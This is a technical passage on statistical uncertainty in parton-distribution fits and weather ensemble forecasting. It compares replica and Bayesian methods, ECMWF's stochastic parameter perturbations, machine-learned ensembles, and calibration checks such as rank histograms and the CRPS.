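Suppose a theory predicts that a quantity equals θ², and the quantity is measured once with a noise standard deviation of 1. If the measurement is 4 and the fit starts from a positive guess, the best fit is θ = 2. The residual is zero, and both formulas give a standard deviation of 0.25 for θ.

If the measurement is instead −1, the best fit is θ = 0, because the theory cannot produce a negative value. J is zero there, so a small change in the data does not move the best fit. The residual is 1 and the second derivative is 2, so A is 2. The replica variance is zero and the approximate Bayesian variance is 0.5.

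These are small-noise approximations, but the exact distributions show the same problem. About 84% of the imitation measurements are negative, and every negative one gives a best fit of exactly zero. A central 68% interval read from the replicas therefore has zero width. The exact posterior has a standard deviation of about 0.54, because a value such as θ = 0.5 fits the measurement almost as well as zero.

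Costantini and colleagues found such spikes in fits to real data. They used 175 measurements of top quarks to estimate 25 Wilson coefficients, numbers that measure possible departures from the Standard Model of particle physics. Their predictions included the squares of the coefficients. The replicas gave a much narrower range than a Bayesian fit for some coefficients and a much wider one for others, and for a few the whole distribution shifted. The developers of SMEFiT, the software used for the comparison, have since deprecated its replica option and say it is reliable only for linear fits.

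The circle example shows errors in both directions. The parameter is an angle, and the model predicts the point at that angle on a circle of radius t₀. The data are one measured point in the plane, at distance ρ (rho) from the centre. The best fit is the point on the circle nearest to the measured one, so the fitted angle is simply the direction of the measured point. Noise that pushes this point sideways by σ changes the angle by about σ/ρ. The replica variance is therefore σ²/ρ², while the Bayesian variance is σ²/(t₀ρ). For a circle of radius 1 and a noise level of 0.1, the standard deviations, in radians, are:

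| Distance of the data from the centre | Replicas | Bayesian posterior |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (inside the circle) | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| 1 (on the circle) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 (outside the circle) | 0.05 | 0.07 |

To see which width matches the actual errors, suppose the true point lies on the circle and many measurements scatter around it. Among those that land at distance ρ from the centre, the density of an angular error φ is proportional to exp(t₀ρ cos φ/σ²). For small errors this is a normal distribution with variance σ²/(t₀ρ), which is the Bayesian variance. So the replicas spread too widely for data inside the circle and too narrowly for data outside it. The excess and shortfall largely cancel over many measurements, so a test of average coverage could miss both.

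The table exaggerates the problem. A measurement at distance 2 would be ten standard deviations from the circle, and any forecaster would reject the model. At distance 1.1, which is one standard deviation from the circle, the two widths differ by about 5%. Plausible data produce a large difference only if the noise is comparable to the circle's radius, so that the model curves noticeably within the range the data allow.

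### How large the difference is in fits to collision data

In deep inelastic scattering, an electron or a similar particle strikes a proton, and the predicted rate is linear in the parton distributions. When two protons collide, each contributes a parton, so the predicted rate is quadratic in the distributions.

Costantini and colleagues used this contrast in a simplified fit. They described the proton with three functions, one for the gluon and two for combinations of quarks, and drew each as straight segments between 12 points. This made the model linear in all 36 of its parameters. They took a published NNPDF result as the truth, simulated data from it, and fitted the data with replicas and with nested sampling, an algorithm that draws from the Bayesian posterior.

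With 2,968 simulated scattering measurements, the replicas and the posterior agreed almost perfectly, and both matched the exact formula. With 1,027 proton–proton measurements, they agreed at middle and high x, but at low x the replicas were much too narrow. The gap was largest for the gluon at x of about 0.0005, where the replica uncertainty was about 90% smaller than the posterior's. With both kinds of data together, the largest gap was about 60%, again for the gluon. The suggested explanation is that the methods agree where the data constrain a function tightly, because a quadratic prediction is almost linear over a short range.

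Some of their replica fits also stopped at a local minimum, a parameter setting that fits the data better than nearby settings but is not the best overall. They had to run several sets of fits from different starting values and keep the best ones.

Unlike this simplified version, the NNPDF procedure fits each replica to a random part of its data and stops when the match to the rest begins to get worse. This keeps the neural network from fitting noise, but it also widens the spread. When Costantini and colleagues did the same with the linear data, using three quarters of the points for each fit, the uncertainties were systematically too large because each replica was fitted to less data.

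One comparison on real data found a smaller difference. *AI-assisted modeling and Bayesian inference of unpolarized quark transverse momentum distributions* (2026) fitted nine parameters, which describe the sideways motion of quarks inside the proton, to 465 data points from 57 data sets. The two methods gave almost the same central predictions, but the Bayesian uncertainty bands were on average 1.23 times as wide as the other method's. The model's curvature may account for only part of this gap, because the Bayesian fit also used a prior that favoured the middle of each parameter's range. Risse and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that the size of the discrepancy in realistic fits of parton distributions was still an open question.

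### Closure tests

A closure test uses simulated data to check whether the stated uncertainties match the errors that actually occur, which comparing replicas with a Bayesian posterior does not show. The tester chooses a truth, simulates measurements from it with realistic noise, and runs the whole fitting procedure without using any knowledge of the truth. After many repetitions with new noise, the tester counts how often the truth fell inside the stated intervals. Jewson and colleagues' experiments with 5,000 simulated data sets, described in the previous section, were tests of this kind. Nobody can run this test on real data, because there is only one set of measurements and the truth is unknown.

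The NNPDF collaboration separates three levels of simulated data:

- Level 0 data have no noise, and the replicas differ only in the starting values of the fit. Ideally they would all reach the same answer. In practice they scatter, which reveals the uncertainty that comes from the fitting procedure itself.
- Level 1 data contain one draw of simulated measurement error, like the results of a real experiment.
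- Level 2 data are the replicas' perturbed copies of the level 1 data.

*Closure testing the NNPDF3.0 methodology* (2014) reported that the collaboration's method could recover a known truth without large signs of bias.

Barontini, Costantini and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the faithfulness of PDF uncertainties in the presence of inconsistent data*, ran a more demanding version. They used a single replica from NNPDF4.0, the collaboration's 2021 fit, as the truth. They simulated 25 sets of measurements from it and fitted 100 replicas to each, or 2,500 fits for every setting they tested. They then divided the distance between each prediction and the truth by the stated uncertainty and took the root mean square of the results, which they call the normalised bias. It is 1 when the stated uncertainties match the errors, higher when the replicas are under-dispersed and lower when they are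 over-dispersed.

When the simulated errors had exactly the stated distribution, the normalised bias was about 0.9. One-standard-deviation intervals contained the truth 72% to 75% of the time, compared with the 68% expected for a normal distribution, so the uncertainties were slightly too large.

### When the data's stated errors are wrong

Experimenters sometimes overlook or underestimate a source of error. Barontini and colleagues imitated this by simulating data with the full errors, then giving the fit a smaller value for the correlated errors, those shared by many measurements, such as a mistake in calibrating a detector. They ran three such fits, understating the errors in a different part of the data each time. The table shows how often the one-standard-deviation intervals contained the truth.

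| Data with understated errors | Points changed, out of those fitted | Errors stated correctly | Correlated errors stated at 33–40% of their size | Correlated errors left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most electron–proton data from the HERA collider | 860 of 2,576 | 72% | 64% | 52% |
| One data set on pairs of electrons or muons | 48 of 3,772 | 74% | 69% | 63% |
| One data set on jets (sprays of particles) | 171 of 3,793 | 75% | 70% | 45% |

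The replicas stayed nearly calibrated even when the fit used little more than a third of the true correlated error. Coverage fell sharply only when the fit left these errors out completely. In the HERA case, the spread shrank while the centre moved only a little. In the jet case, the spread hardly changed, but the estimate of the gluon distribution moved far from the truth. Predictions for data outside the fit were also less accurate. For the total rate of top-quark pair production, which depends heavily on the gluon, the typical error was more than five times the stated uncertainty.

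Physicists cannot calculate the normalised bias for real data, so Barontini and colleagues also tested a way to find inconsistent data sets that doesn't require knowing the truth. They flag any data set that fits unexpectedly badly and repeat the fit with as much weight on it as on all the other data combined. If it still fits badly, or if other data sets now fit much worse, they treat it as inconsistent.

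### Why a closure test cannot detect model error

In these closure tests, the same theory generates the data and fits them, so a mistake in the theory cannot show up as an error in the result. The assumed truth is also an earlier output of the neural network, so the network can certainly represent it. Passing a closure test is evidence that the procedure would recover the right answer if the model were right, but it does not test whether the model is right.

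The bus forecast would also pass a closure test, because trips simulated from "distance divided by speed" never include the wait at the timetable stop.

*The Path to Proton Structure at One-Percent Accuracy* (2021), in which the NNPDF collaboration presents NNPDF4.0, states that its closure tests check only the part of the uncertainty that comes from errors in the data, and only if the distribution of those errors is known exactly. The tests also apply only where there are data. *Bayesian Approach to Inverse Problems* (2021), which sets out the statistics behind the tests, notes that the theoretical predictions leave out smaller terms and recommends that future closure tests include the resulting uncertainty. Repeating the tests with a different truth would also be useful, because the 2025 tests all used the same one.

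### How the method's defenders reply

NNPDF's main defence against the 2024 finding is its closure tests. These compare the replicas with a known truth, whereas Costantini and colleagues compared the width of the replicas with that of a Bayesian posterior, which depends on a prior. The tests also use the full procedure, including the neural network and the quadratic proton–proton data. When the stated errors were correct, no data set had a normalised bias that rounded to more than 1.0. If the replicas were far too narrow throughout a realistic fit, some of these values should have been well above 1.

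This is strong evidence about the quantities the tests covered, but weaker evidence about parton distributions at values of x that the data hardly constrain. The normalised bias is also an average over simulated data sets, so errors could cancel in it, as in the circle example.

To check whether their model was nearly linear close to the best fit, Risse and colleagues sampled the Bayesian posterior directly. They found that some parameters did not behave linearly even very close to the minimum. Another possible reply, that a model only has to be nearly linear in that region, therefore does not cover their fit.

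The defenders also see an advantage in how replicas deal with conflicting data. *Parton distribution functions and theory parameters* (2026), which gives the NNPDF view, says that the collaboration looks for inconsistent data sets and removes the conflict before fitting, whereas other groups widen their uncertainties with a tolerance. The approach depends on finding the faulty data. In the jet test, coverage fell to 45% when one data set of 171 points had badly understated errors.

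The replica method also has practical advantages. The fits are independent, so many computers can run them in parallel, and each fit takes less computation than sampling a posterior. When a new measurement arrives, physicists can give more weight to the replicas that predicted it well instead of repeating the whole analysis. *Colibri* (2025), a software tool for fitting parton distributions, includes the replica method for comparison and compatibility with existing practice, but recommends nested sampling for fully nonlinear problems.

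To test a given fit with less computation, Costantini proposes calculating the residual-weighted Hessian at the best fit. Its size would show how far the replicas depart from the Bayesian posterior, and its sign would show whether they are too narrow or too wide in each direction. He has done this for the square and the circle and names a full NNPDF fit as the next step.

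## How are parameters perturbed while a weather forecast runs?

A replica keeps one set of parameter values throughout, but a weather model's parameters can vary during the run, by different amounts in different parts of the world. In November 2024, ECMWF adopted a scheme that works this way, called Stochastically Perturbed Parametrizations (SPP). It replaced a simpler scheme, Stochastically Perturbed Parametrization Tendencies (SPPT), which had been in use since 1998.

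Both schemes add spread that ECMWF's first ensembles, which perturbed only the starting state, lacked. Lock (2023), in *Representing model uncertainty*, found that forecasts from December 2019 still had too little spread without the schemes.

### Multiplying the total by noise

At every time step, the parametrizations of clouds, turbulence and other small processes change the wind, temperature and humidity in each grid box. Modellers call the sum of these changes the physics tendency. SPPT multiplies it by a random factor:

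perturbed tendency = (1 + μr) × tendency

Here r is a random number between −1 and 1, so the factor cannot reverse the direction of the change. The number μ is 1 through most of the atmosphere and falls to zero near the ground, where the noise would create too much spread. If the formulas warm a grid box by 0.4°C an hour where μ is 1, and r is 0.5, that member warms by 0.6°C an hour.

The values of r form a map that changes slowly with time. Lock describes it as the sum of three random patterns:

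| Standard deviation | Typical duration | Typical size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 6 hours | 500 km |
| 0.14 | 3 days | 1,000 km |
| 0.048 | 30 days | 2,000 km |

The perturbation patterns need to last for some time and cover a wide area. When Lock drew r independently for every grid point and time step, the ensemble gained little spread because neighbouring perturbations cancelled each other out. When she used one value for the whole globe and the whole forecast, the errors grew.

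SPPT improved forecasts, but it has physical flaws. It multiplies all the processes in a column of air by one factor, so it can strengthen the heating but cannot move it to a different height. It also cannot create a cloud at a time step when the formulas produce none. And it changes the moisture in the air without changing the rain and evaporation at the surface to match. In a test by ECMWF, the unaccounted-for moisture was in some places nearly as large as the rainfall.

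### Perturbing the numbers inside the formulas

SPP applies the noise inside the formulas, so the rain, evaporation and radiation that a member calculates include it. Moisture and energy then balance about as well as in an unperturbed forecast. The scientists who develop the formulas chose to perturb 27 uncertain quantities that strongly affect the forecast.

| Part of the model | Quantities | Examples |
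|---|---|---|
| Surface, turbulence and mountains | 7 | Drag of the surface on the wind; roughness of small-scale terrain |
| Convection (rising air in storms) | 8 | How fast a cloud mixes with the air around it; how readily its water turns to rain |
| Other cloud and precipitation | 7 | Humidity at which cloud begins to form; evaporation of falling rain |
| Radiation | 5 | Size of cloud droplets; amount of dust and other aerosol |

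Ollinaho, Lock and colleagues (2016), in *Towards process-level representation of model uncertainties*, give the formula for the original version:

perturbed value = standard value × exp(Ψ)

Ψ (psi) is a random number from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Its exponential is always positive, so a drag coefficient or a rain rate keeps its sign. If the mean of Ψ is zero, half of the perturbed values lie above the standard value and half below. If the mean is −σ²/2, the perturbed values average to the standard value. A mean of zero gave better forecasts for most quantities, and the team used −σ²/2 for those near the ground.

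In the main version, σ ranged from 0.1 to 0.8. In a sample map with σ at 0.3, about 80% of grid points had between 0.67 and 1.5 times the standard value, compared with 45% with σ at 0.8. The transport of momentum by convection is an exception, as it has a normal distribution with mean 1 and can turn negative. Storms usually even out differences in wind between heights, but large organised storm systems can increase them.

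Experts estimated these distributions, and the developers then adjusted them. ECMWF reports several rounds of changes to get the right amount of variance at all forecast ranges. The distributions are therefore not posteriors like those for the straight line through ten points. A good match between spread and error comes partly from this tuning, so it is weak evidence that the distributions describe what scientists know about each parameter.

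### Random patterns in space and time

Each quantity has its own random map in each member, and the same factor applies at every height above a given point. The map changes from one time step to the next by a simple rule:

new pattern = φ × old pattern + fresh noise

The number φ (phi) is exp(−Δt/τ), where Δt is the length of a time step and τ (tau) is the time over which the pattern fades. In the original tests, τ was 72 hours and a time step was 30 minutes, so φ was 0.993. The pattern's correlation with its starting form was 0.72 after one day, 0.37 after three days and 0.05 after nine. The fresh noise is scaled to keep the overall variance constant.

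The computer builds the map from waves of different lengths and gives less noise to the short ones, so nearby places get similar values. The patterns in the original version were about 2,000 km across. The version adopted in 2024 combines 1,000 km patterns that last about three days with 3,000 km patterns that last about 30 days.

### What the experiments found

Ollinaho and colleagues tested these choices in 15-day forecasts on a 50 km grid, with 21 members and start dates spread over a year. They compared their reference version with three others:

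| Version | Size of perturbations | Size and duration of patterns | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | σ as chosen | 2,000 km, 72 hours | More spread than the other three |
| Halved | Half of σ | 2,000 km, 72 hours | Least spread for the first six days |
| Small patterns | σ as chosen | 500 km, 6 hours | Less spread than the reference |
| Fixed | σ as chosen | Whole globe, whole forecast | Less spread, and the largest error in the ensemble mean |

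Small changes to σ made little difference to the spread, so the scheme does not depend on the exact values.

The result for fixed perturbations is surprising because a fixed draw gave the bus forecast its largest spread. Ollinaho and colleagues suggest that the processes interact and that modellers have tuned them to work together. Independent draws held for the whole forecast can disrupt this tuning. Draws that account for the correlations between parameters might avoid the problem, but the team considered it an open question how to apply them.

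They then compared SPP with SPPT using the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which measures the error of a whole predictive distribution and is lower for better forecasts. For tropical winds about 1.5 km up on day five, SPPT lowered the CRPS by 9% and SPP by 6%, compared with an ensemble that perturbed only the starting states. Outside the tropics, both lowered it by about 2%. SPP gave better forecasts of temperature near the ground for the first couple of days, while SPPT was better for most quantities in the upper air after day one. The comparison favoured SPPT somewhat, because ECMWF had tuned the starting perturbations for use with it.

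ECMWF therefore revised SPP before adopting it. In *Stochastic representation of model uncertainties at ECMWF* (2021), Leutbecher, Lang and colleagues raised the number of perturbed quantities from 19 to 27, changed several distributions and cut the size of the patterns from 2,000 to 1,000 km. The smaller patterns corrected excess spread at large scales. With all the changes, SPP was about as skilful as SPPT.

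The final tests before the switch from SPPT to SPP used 282 start dates and a 9 km grid. According to ECMWF, SPP improved tropical temperature scores by about 10% at two heights and made tropical wind scores 1 to 2% worse. Spread in the upper air outside the tropics fell by 1 to 2%. SPPT had given too much spread for the Madden–Julian Oscillation, a large pattern of tropical weather that forecasters use to look weeks ahead, and the spread from SPP matched the forecast error much more closely. Spread rose near the ground, and for wind at 10 metres it was about 25% larger two days into the forecast.

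### The 2026 revision

The spread in near-surface wind was too large. IFS Cycle 50r1 therefore draws the perturbations to surface drag from a narrower range, and from a uniform distribution instead of a log-normal one. This cut the spread of 10-metre wind by 15% (Polichtchouk, Massart and Kipling, 2025, *Upgrade to IFS Cycle 50r1*). ECMWF put the new version into service on 12 May 2026.

The correction made some scores worse. *IFS Cycle 50r1 and AIFS v2*, a March 2026 presentation by Chevallier, Clare and Lang, reports that scores for 10-metre wind and precipitation fell by 1 to 3%, partly because of the smaller spread. Polichtchouk and colleagues attribute part of this drop to a difference in scale between observations and forecasts. A weather station measures the wind at one point, whereas the model forecasts an average over a grid box about 9 km wide. The measurements vary more than the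 averages, so an ensemble with too much spread can match them better than one with the correct spread. When Polichtchouk and colleagues allowed for this difference, the two versions had nearly equal wind scores, and the drop in the precipitation score halved.

ECMWF is also extending the method to other parts of the model. In *The impact of stochastic sea ice perturbations on seasonal forecasts* (2026), Strommen, Mayer and colleagues perturbed nine sea-ice parameters, including the strength of the ice and its drag on the ocean. They ran six-month, 50-member forecasts starting every May and November between 1993 and 2023. The perturbations increased the spread of ice cover and thickness by around 10%, which improved the calibration of previously under-dispersed forecasts. They also changed the average amount of ice, although the noise itself averaged out. The team dropped perturbations to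 the ice's reflectivity because they changed this average too much.

### Where the starting states come from

A forecast needs a starting value for every variable in every grid box, and observations supply only some of these values. Weather centres fill the gaps by data assimilation. They take a short forecast from the previous starting state and adjust it to fit the new observations, weighting both by their expected errors. The calculation resembles the χ² fits of the previous section, but it estimates the state of the atmosphere instead of the parameters.

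ECMWF runs an Ensemble of Data Assimilations to estimate how uncertain the forecast's starting state is. Each member adds random errors to the observations, drawn from the distribution of the real measurement errors, and adjusts its own short forecast to fit the perturbed observations. The model perturbations are also active in those short forecasts. Each member in effect produces a replica of the starting state.

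Observations need perturbing because the ensemble's variance would otherwise be too small. Suppose the short forecast gives 10°C, a thermometer reads 12°C, and each has an error variance of 1. The best estimate is the average, 11°C, with an error variance of 0.5. If all members use the same reading of 12°C, only their short forecasts differ. Averaging each forecast with that reading halves the members' deviations, so their variance falls to 0.25 instead of 0.5. Perturbing the reading separately for each member, with a variance of 1, adds the missing 0.25.

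The same holds for any error variances B for the short forecast and R for the observation. The best estimate gives the observation a weight of K = B/(B + R), and the variance of the members is

(1 − K)²B + K²R = BR/(B + R)

The right-hand side is the error variance of the best estimate. Without perturbed observations, the K²R term is missing.

The spread of this ensemble also helps to set the weight K at the next assimilation. If the members differ too little, the system gives the observations too little weight relative to its own short forecast. ECMWF found that too little spread near the ground had limited its use of temperature readings there, and that SPP helped to correct this.

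Before a forecast starts, ECMWF shifts the ensemble members so that they centre on its best single estimate of the atmosphere. When a member placed a tropical cyclone somewhere other than the best estimate did, this shift could leave the member with two storm centres, as happened to two members in a test with Cyclone Freddy on 17 February 2023. Since May 2026, ECMWF has shifted only the large-scale patterns in the upper air and kept each member's own small-scale detail.

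ECMWF also still adds fast-growing perturbations to the starting states, as its first ensembles did. SPP and a finer grid in the data assimilation allowed it to make these perturbations smaller in 2024. The reduction should remove some of the excess spread in winter storm tracks during the first days of a forecast.

### Weather models that learn their own perturbations

Several newer weather models are neural networks trained on past weather to predict the atmosphere six or twelve hours ahead. They use each prediction as the input for the next. A network that always gives the same output for the same input produces only one forecast. To make an ensemble, developers add random noise and train the network on the CRPS, which is the average distance of the members from the outcome minus half the average distance between members. Training then sets the size of the perturbations, which people set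 by hand for SPP.

Google DeepMind's FGN is the closest to perturbed parameters. In *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025), Alet, Price and colleagues describe how it draws 32 random numbers for each member at every six-hour step. These numbers change the network's parameters:

θ = θ* + Δε

Here ε (epsilon) is the set of random numbers, θ* is the average parameter values, and Δ (delta) is a matrix that turns ε into parameter changes. Training finds both θ* and Δ. Alet and colleagues compare the method to SPP.

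This noise represents the randomness of the weather. Four networks, trained from different random starting values, represent uncertainty about the model, and each produces 14 of the 56 members. They serve as four draws to approximate the integral over parameter values from section 2. All four have the same design and training data, so they can share errors that the differences between them do not reveal.

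In forecasts for 2023, FGN's spread-to-error ratio (the spread divided by the typical error of the ensemble mean) was close to the target of 1 at all ranges up to 15 days. GenCast, an earlier DeepMind model that refines random noise into a weather map over many steps, had a ratio slightly further from 1 over the first five to seven days. FGN's CRPS was 6.5% lower than GenCast's on average.

Nvidia's FourCastNet 3 (Bonev, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) generates its noise with a method taken from the weather services, which the 2009 ECMWF report *Stochastic Parametrization and Model Uncertainty* describes. The network receives eight random maps of different scales as input. In 50-member forecasts for 2020, the ratio of ensemble spread to forecast error was near 1. The ensemble was slightly over-dispersed for the first 24 hours, then under-dispersed, and later close to calibrated.

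The CRPS has a weakness as a training target because it usually scores each location separately. Shuffling the ensemble members differently at each location would leave the score unchanged but produce maps that make no physical sense. FourCastNet 3 therefore adds a training term that compares the sizes of weather patterns with those in real data. FGN is trained without such a term, but its 32 random numbers act on the whole globe at once, which probably makes coherent maps easier for the network to produce than incoherent ones.

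ECMWF runs its own learned ensemble, AIFS ENS, alongside the physics-based one, and upgraded it to version 2 on the same day in May 2026. The research model behind it, AIFS-CRPS, is also trained on the CRPS, but its noise differs from place to place. Bonev and colleagues found that AIFS-CRPS and GenCast both build up too much small-scale detail as the forecast goes on.

Almeida, Otero and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting*, tried to separate the sources of the spread. They started from Aardvark, a network that forecasts directly from raw observations, without a weather centre's data assimilation. They added noise where the network takes in the observations, and randomly switched off parts of the network (dropout) while it calculated the forecast. Seven draws of the noise with seven dropout runs each gave 49 members.

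| Ensemble | What makes the members differ | Spread-to-error ratio |
|---|---|---|
| FGN | Random changes to the parameters; four networks | Close to 1 up to day 15 |
| GenCast | Random noise refined into a weather map | Close to 1, slightly less so in the first 5 to 7 days |
| FourCastNet 3 | Eight random maps | Near 1: slightly above for 24 hours, then below, then back towards 1 |
| Aardvark ensemble | Noise on the observations; dropout | 1.03 on day 1, 0.95 on day 5, 0.93 on day 10 |
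| ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, in the Aardvark comparison | Starting states and model physics | 1.24 on day 1, later just above 1 |

The teams used different test periods and different records of the true weather, so small differences between rows mean little.

The Aardvark ensemble's total spread was about right, but the split between observation noise and dropout is less certain. At the start of the forecast, when only observation noise was active, the ratio of spread to error was 0.60. From day one, dropout supplied nearly all the spread. Some of the error that dropout accounts for probably comes from the observations.

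Its forecasts were also much less accurate than ECMWF's. Its CRPS was 71% higher on day one, although its spread-error ratio was closer to 1. The ratio compares an ensemble's spread only with its own error, so a poor forecast with a correspondingly large spread can score as well as a good one.

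## How is ensemble spread checked against outcomes?

Each spread-to-error ratio in the previous section came from many forecasts, because a single outcome gives almost no evidence about the spread of a single forecast. Suppose a calibrated forecast of tomorrow's temperature is normal with a spread of 2°C. Its error will be smaller than 0.13°C one time in twenty and larger than 3.9°C one time in twenty. An error of 3.9°C could therefore come from a calibrated forecast by chance, or from a forecast whose spread was half what it should have been, and the day can't be repeated to find out which.

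Testers pool many forecasts and check whether the outcomes, taken together, behave like members of their ensembles, as Dirkson and Buehner (2025) explain in *Are We Misdiagnosing Ensemble Forecast Reliability*.

### Exchangeability

Random quantities are exchangeable if reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. For example, someone might write the forecasts of ten members and the actual outcome on a new set of eleven unlabelled cards each day. If the outcome is exchangeable with the members, a person who sees only the cards will pick out the outcome one time in eleven on average, however many sets they have studied.

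Bröcker and Kantz (2011), in *The concept of exchangeability in ensemble forecasting*, explain why exchangeability is a weaker condition than independence. If someone draws red and blue balls from an urn without putting them back, each draw changes the odds for the next, but every ordering of the same colours is equally likely. Similarly, the members of a weather ensemble are not independent over a year, because they are all warm in July and cold in January. They can still be exchangeable with each other and with the outcome.

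Checks that use only means and variances need even less. Dirkson and Buehner list three conditions, which apply to a long record of forecasts:

- The outcome has the same mean as each member.
- The outcome has the same variance as each member.
- The covariance between the outcome and a member equals the covariance between two members.

Together, the last two conditions mean that a member predicts the real outcome as well as it predicts another member.

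### The spread–error identity

These conditions determine how large the error of the ensemble mean should be. Let σ² be the variance of each member and of the outcome, c the covariance between any two of them, and n the number of members. The ensemble variance S², calculated with the divisor n − 1, equals half the average squared difference between two members. That squared difference is 2(σ² − c) on average, so

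E[S²] = σ² − c

The ensemble mean X̄ has variance c + (σ² − c)/n, and its covariance with the outcome Y is c. Its expected squared error is therefore

E[(Y − X̄)²] = σ² + c + (σ² − c)/n − 2c = (σ² − c)(1 + 1/n)

which gives the spread–error identity:

E[(Y − X̄)²] = (n + 1)/n × E[S²]

The extra 1/n accounts for the difference between the mean of a few members and the centre of the distribution they come from. With a spread of 2°C, the typical error should be 2.10°C for 10 members and 2.02°C for 50.

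To apply the identity, testers divide the average ensemble variance over all forecasts by the average squared error over the same forecasts, then take the square root. Bonev and colleagues also multiply by √((n + 1)/n), so that a calibrated ensemble scores 1. Roberts and Leutbecher (2024) explain in *Unbiased evaluation and calibration of ensemble forecast anomalies* that the factor under the root becomes (n + 1)/(n − 1) if the software calculates the variance with the divisor n. Omitting the factor with that divisor gives a ratio of 0.90 for a perfect 10-member ensemble and 0.98 for a perfect 50-member one.

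The ratio also has a sampling error. If the errors are normal and the spread is the same every day, the ratio's standard error with 100 independent outcomes is about 7%, so a measured ratio of 0.95 would be no evidence of under-dispersion.

A ratio well below 1 means that the forecasts contain errors that the spread does not represent. *Ranked Right, Sized Wrong* (2026), a study of river-flow forecasts, explains how this can happen. It splits each member's error into a part that all members share and a part of its own. The shared part cancels out of the differences between members, so it is missing from the spread but counts fully in the squared error.

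The simplest shared error is a constant bias. If a 50-member ensemble has a spread of 2°C and is always 1°C too cold, the expected squared error rises from 4.08 to 5.08°C² and the ratio falls to 0.90. Adding 1°C to every member would remove the bias without changing the spread, so testers often subtract the average bias before they compare spread with error.

Forecasters who look weeks or months ahead subtract the model's average over past years from each forecast, and the observed average from each observation. When the record is short, this can distort the ratio of spread to error. Roberts and Leutbecher calculated the effect on a perfect ensemble when the averages cover five years. If the average includes the year being tested, it moves towards that year's value, so the error looks too small and the ratio comes out about 12% too high. Leaving that year out makes the ratio about 11% too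 low. They give a correction for each method.

### Does the error grow with the spread?

The ratio of spread to error can average 1 even if the spread does not distinguish uncertain days from predictable ones. To check whether it does, forecasters sort the forecasts by ensemble variance, divide them into groups, and compare each group's average variance with its average squared error. Ideally the two are equal in every group, so plotting one against the other gives a line with a slope of 1.

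The individual errors scatter widely around that line. With a spread of 2°C, a normally distributed error is below 0.25°C one day in ten and above 3.3°C one day in ten. *A probabilistic approach to forecast the uncertainty with ensemble spread* (2015) concludes that an error forecast based on the spread should be a probability distribution. Whitaker and Loughe (1998), in *The relationship between ensemble spread and ensemble mean skill*, argued that even a perfect ensemble need not show a high correlation between spread and error. They expected the correlation to be larger where the spread varies a lot from day to day, and the spread to be most informative when it is unusually large or small.

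Small ensembles can also flatten the slope of error against spread, even when they are calibrated. Spaeth and Roberts (2026), in *Ensemble size effects on conditional reliability estimates*, simulated 200,000 forecasts in which the outcome and the members came from the same normal distribution. The slope was still below 1, and it was flattest for the smallest ensembles. This is regression to the mean, because a group of forecasts with unusually large spread includes some whose members fell far apart by chance, and the errors of those forecasts are no larger than usual.

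In one of Spaeth and Roberts's setups, where the true variance differs between forecasts by about 26% of its average, the expected slope is about 0.24 with 11 members, 0.61 with 51 and 0.89 with 250. A tester who expected a slope of 1 would wrongly blame the forecasts. Spaeth and Roberts show how to calculate the expected slope from the ensemble alone and recommend it as the benchmark. The same flattening affects event probabilities. In their simulations, events with a high forecast probability happened somewhat less often than forecast, and those with a low forecast probability somewhat more often.

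### Coverage and the rank histogram

Coverage is easier to check because it only requires counting. The earlier coverage figures for small ensembles relied on the outcome being equally likely to fall into any of the n + 1 gaps formed by n sorted members. Bröcker and Kantz prove that exchangeability is enough for this, even without independence. The ensemble's full range therefore contains the outcome with probability (n − 1)/(n + 1), which is 82% for 10 members and 96% for 50.

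If a 10-member ensemble forecasts the temperature on 100 independent days, its range should contain the outcome on about 82 of them, with a standard error of about 4 days. A count of 78 would be unremarkable, but a count of 60 would be strong evidence that something is wrong.

A rank histogram shows more detail. For each forecast, the tester sorts the n members and records which of the n + 1 gaps the outcome falls into, counting the open ranges at both ends. The histogram shows how often outcomes fall into each gap. With 10 members there are 11 gaps, and each should contain 9.1% of the outcomes. The table shows the effects of various faults in normal forecasts.

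| 10-member ensemble | Outcome below all members | Outcome above all members | Outcome within the range | Shape of the histogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 9.1% | 9.1% | 82% | Flat |
| Half the correct spread | 23% | 23% | 54% | U-shaped |
| Twice the correct spread | 1.8% | 1.8% | 96% | Domed |
| Correct spread, but too low by one spread | 1.3% | 32% | 66% | Sloped |

A U-shaped rank histogram usually means that the ensemble has too little spread, a dome that it has too much, and a slope that it is biased. However, *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* (2001) notes that bias which changes with the situation can also produce a U, and even a flat histogram can come from a miscalibrated ensemble, as the next section explains.

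The Aardvark ensemble from the previous section is mildly under-dispersed. It has 49 members, so the two outer gaps together should contain 4% of the outcomes. When Almeida and colleagues tested it against a gridded weather record, they found between 4.6% and 5.2% on day ten, depending on the variable. Against weather-station temperature readings, the outer gaps contained 6% to 8%.

### The probability integral transform

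When the forecast is a continuous distribution instead of a set of members, the probability integral transform replaces the rank. It is the probability the forecast gave to values at or below the outcome. If the forecasts are calibrated, then over many forecasts 10% of outcomes fall below the forecast's 10th percentile, 50% below its median, and so on, so the transform is spread evenly between 0 and 1.

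In the straight-line example, the full predictive distribution for t = 15 had a mean of 9.5 and a spread of 1.48. A measurement of 11.0 would be 1.01 spreads above the mean, giving a transform of 0.84. The plug-in forecast has the same mean but a spread of only 1, so the same measurement gives 0.93. Over many repetitions with new data, about 27% of the plug-in forecast's transform values are below 0.05 or above 0.95, instead of the 10% expected of a calibrated forecast, so their histogram would be U-shaped.

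### The continuous ranked probability score

The CRPS, which the previous section used to compare weather ensembles, is in the units of the forecast. For an outcome y it is

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − H(x − y))² dx

Here F(x) is the share of members at or below x, and H is a step function that jumps from 0 to 1 at the outcome. The score equals the members' average distance from the outcome minus half their average distance from each other.

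Suppose three members forecast 10, 12 and 14°C and the temperature turns out to be 13°C. The members are 3, 1 and 1 degrees from the outcome, or 1.67 on average. The distances between members are 2, 4 and 2 degrees. The basic formula averages over all nine ordered pairs, including each member paired with itself, which gives 16/9, or 1.78. The score is the average distance from the outcome minus half the average distance between members, or 1.67 − 0.89 = 0.78°C.

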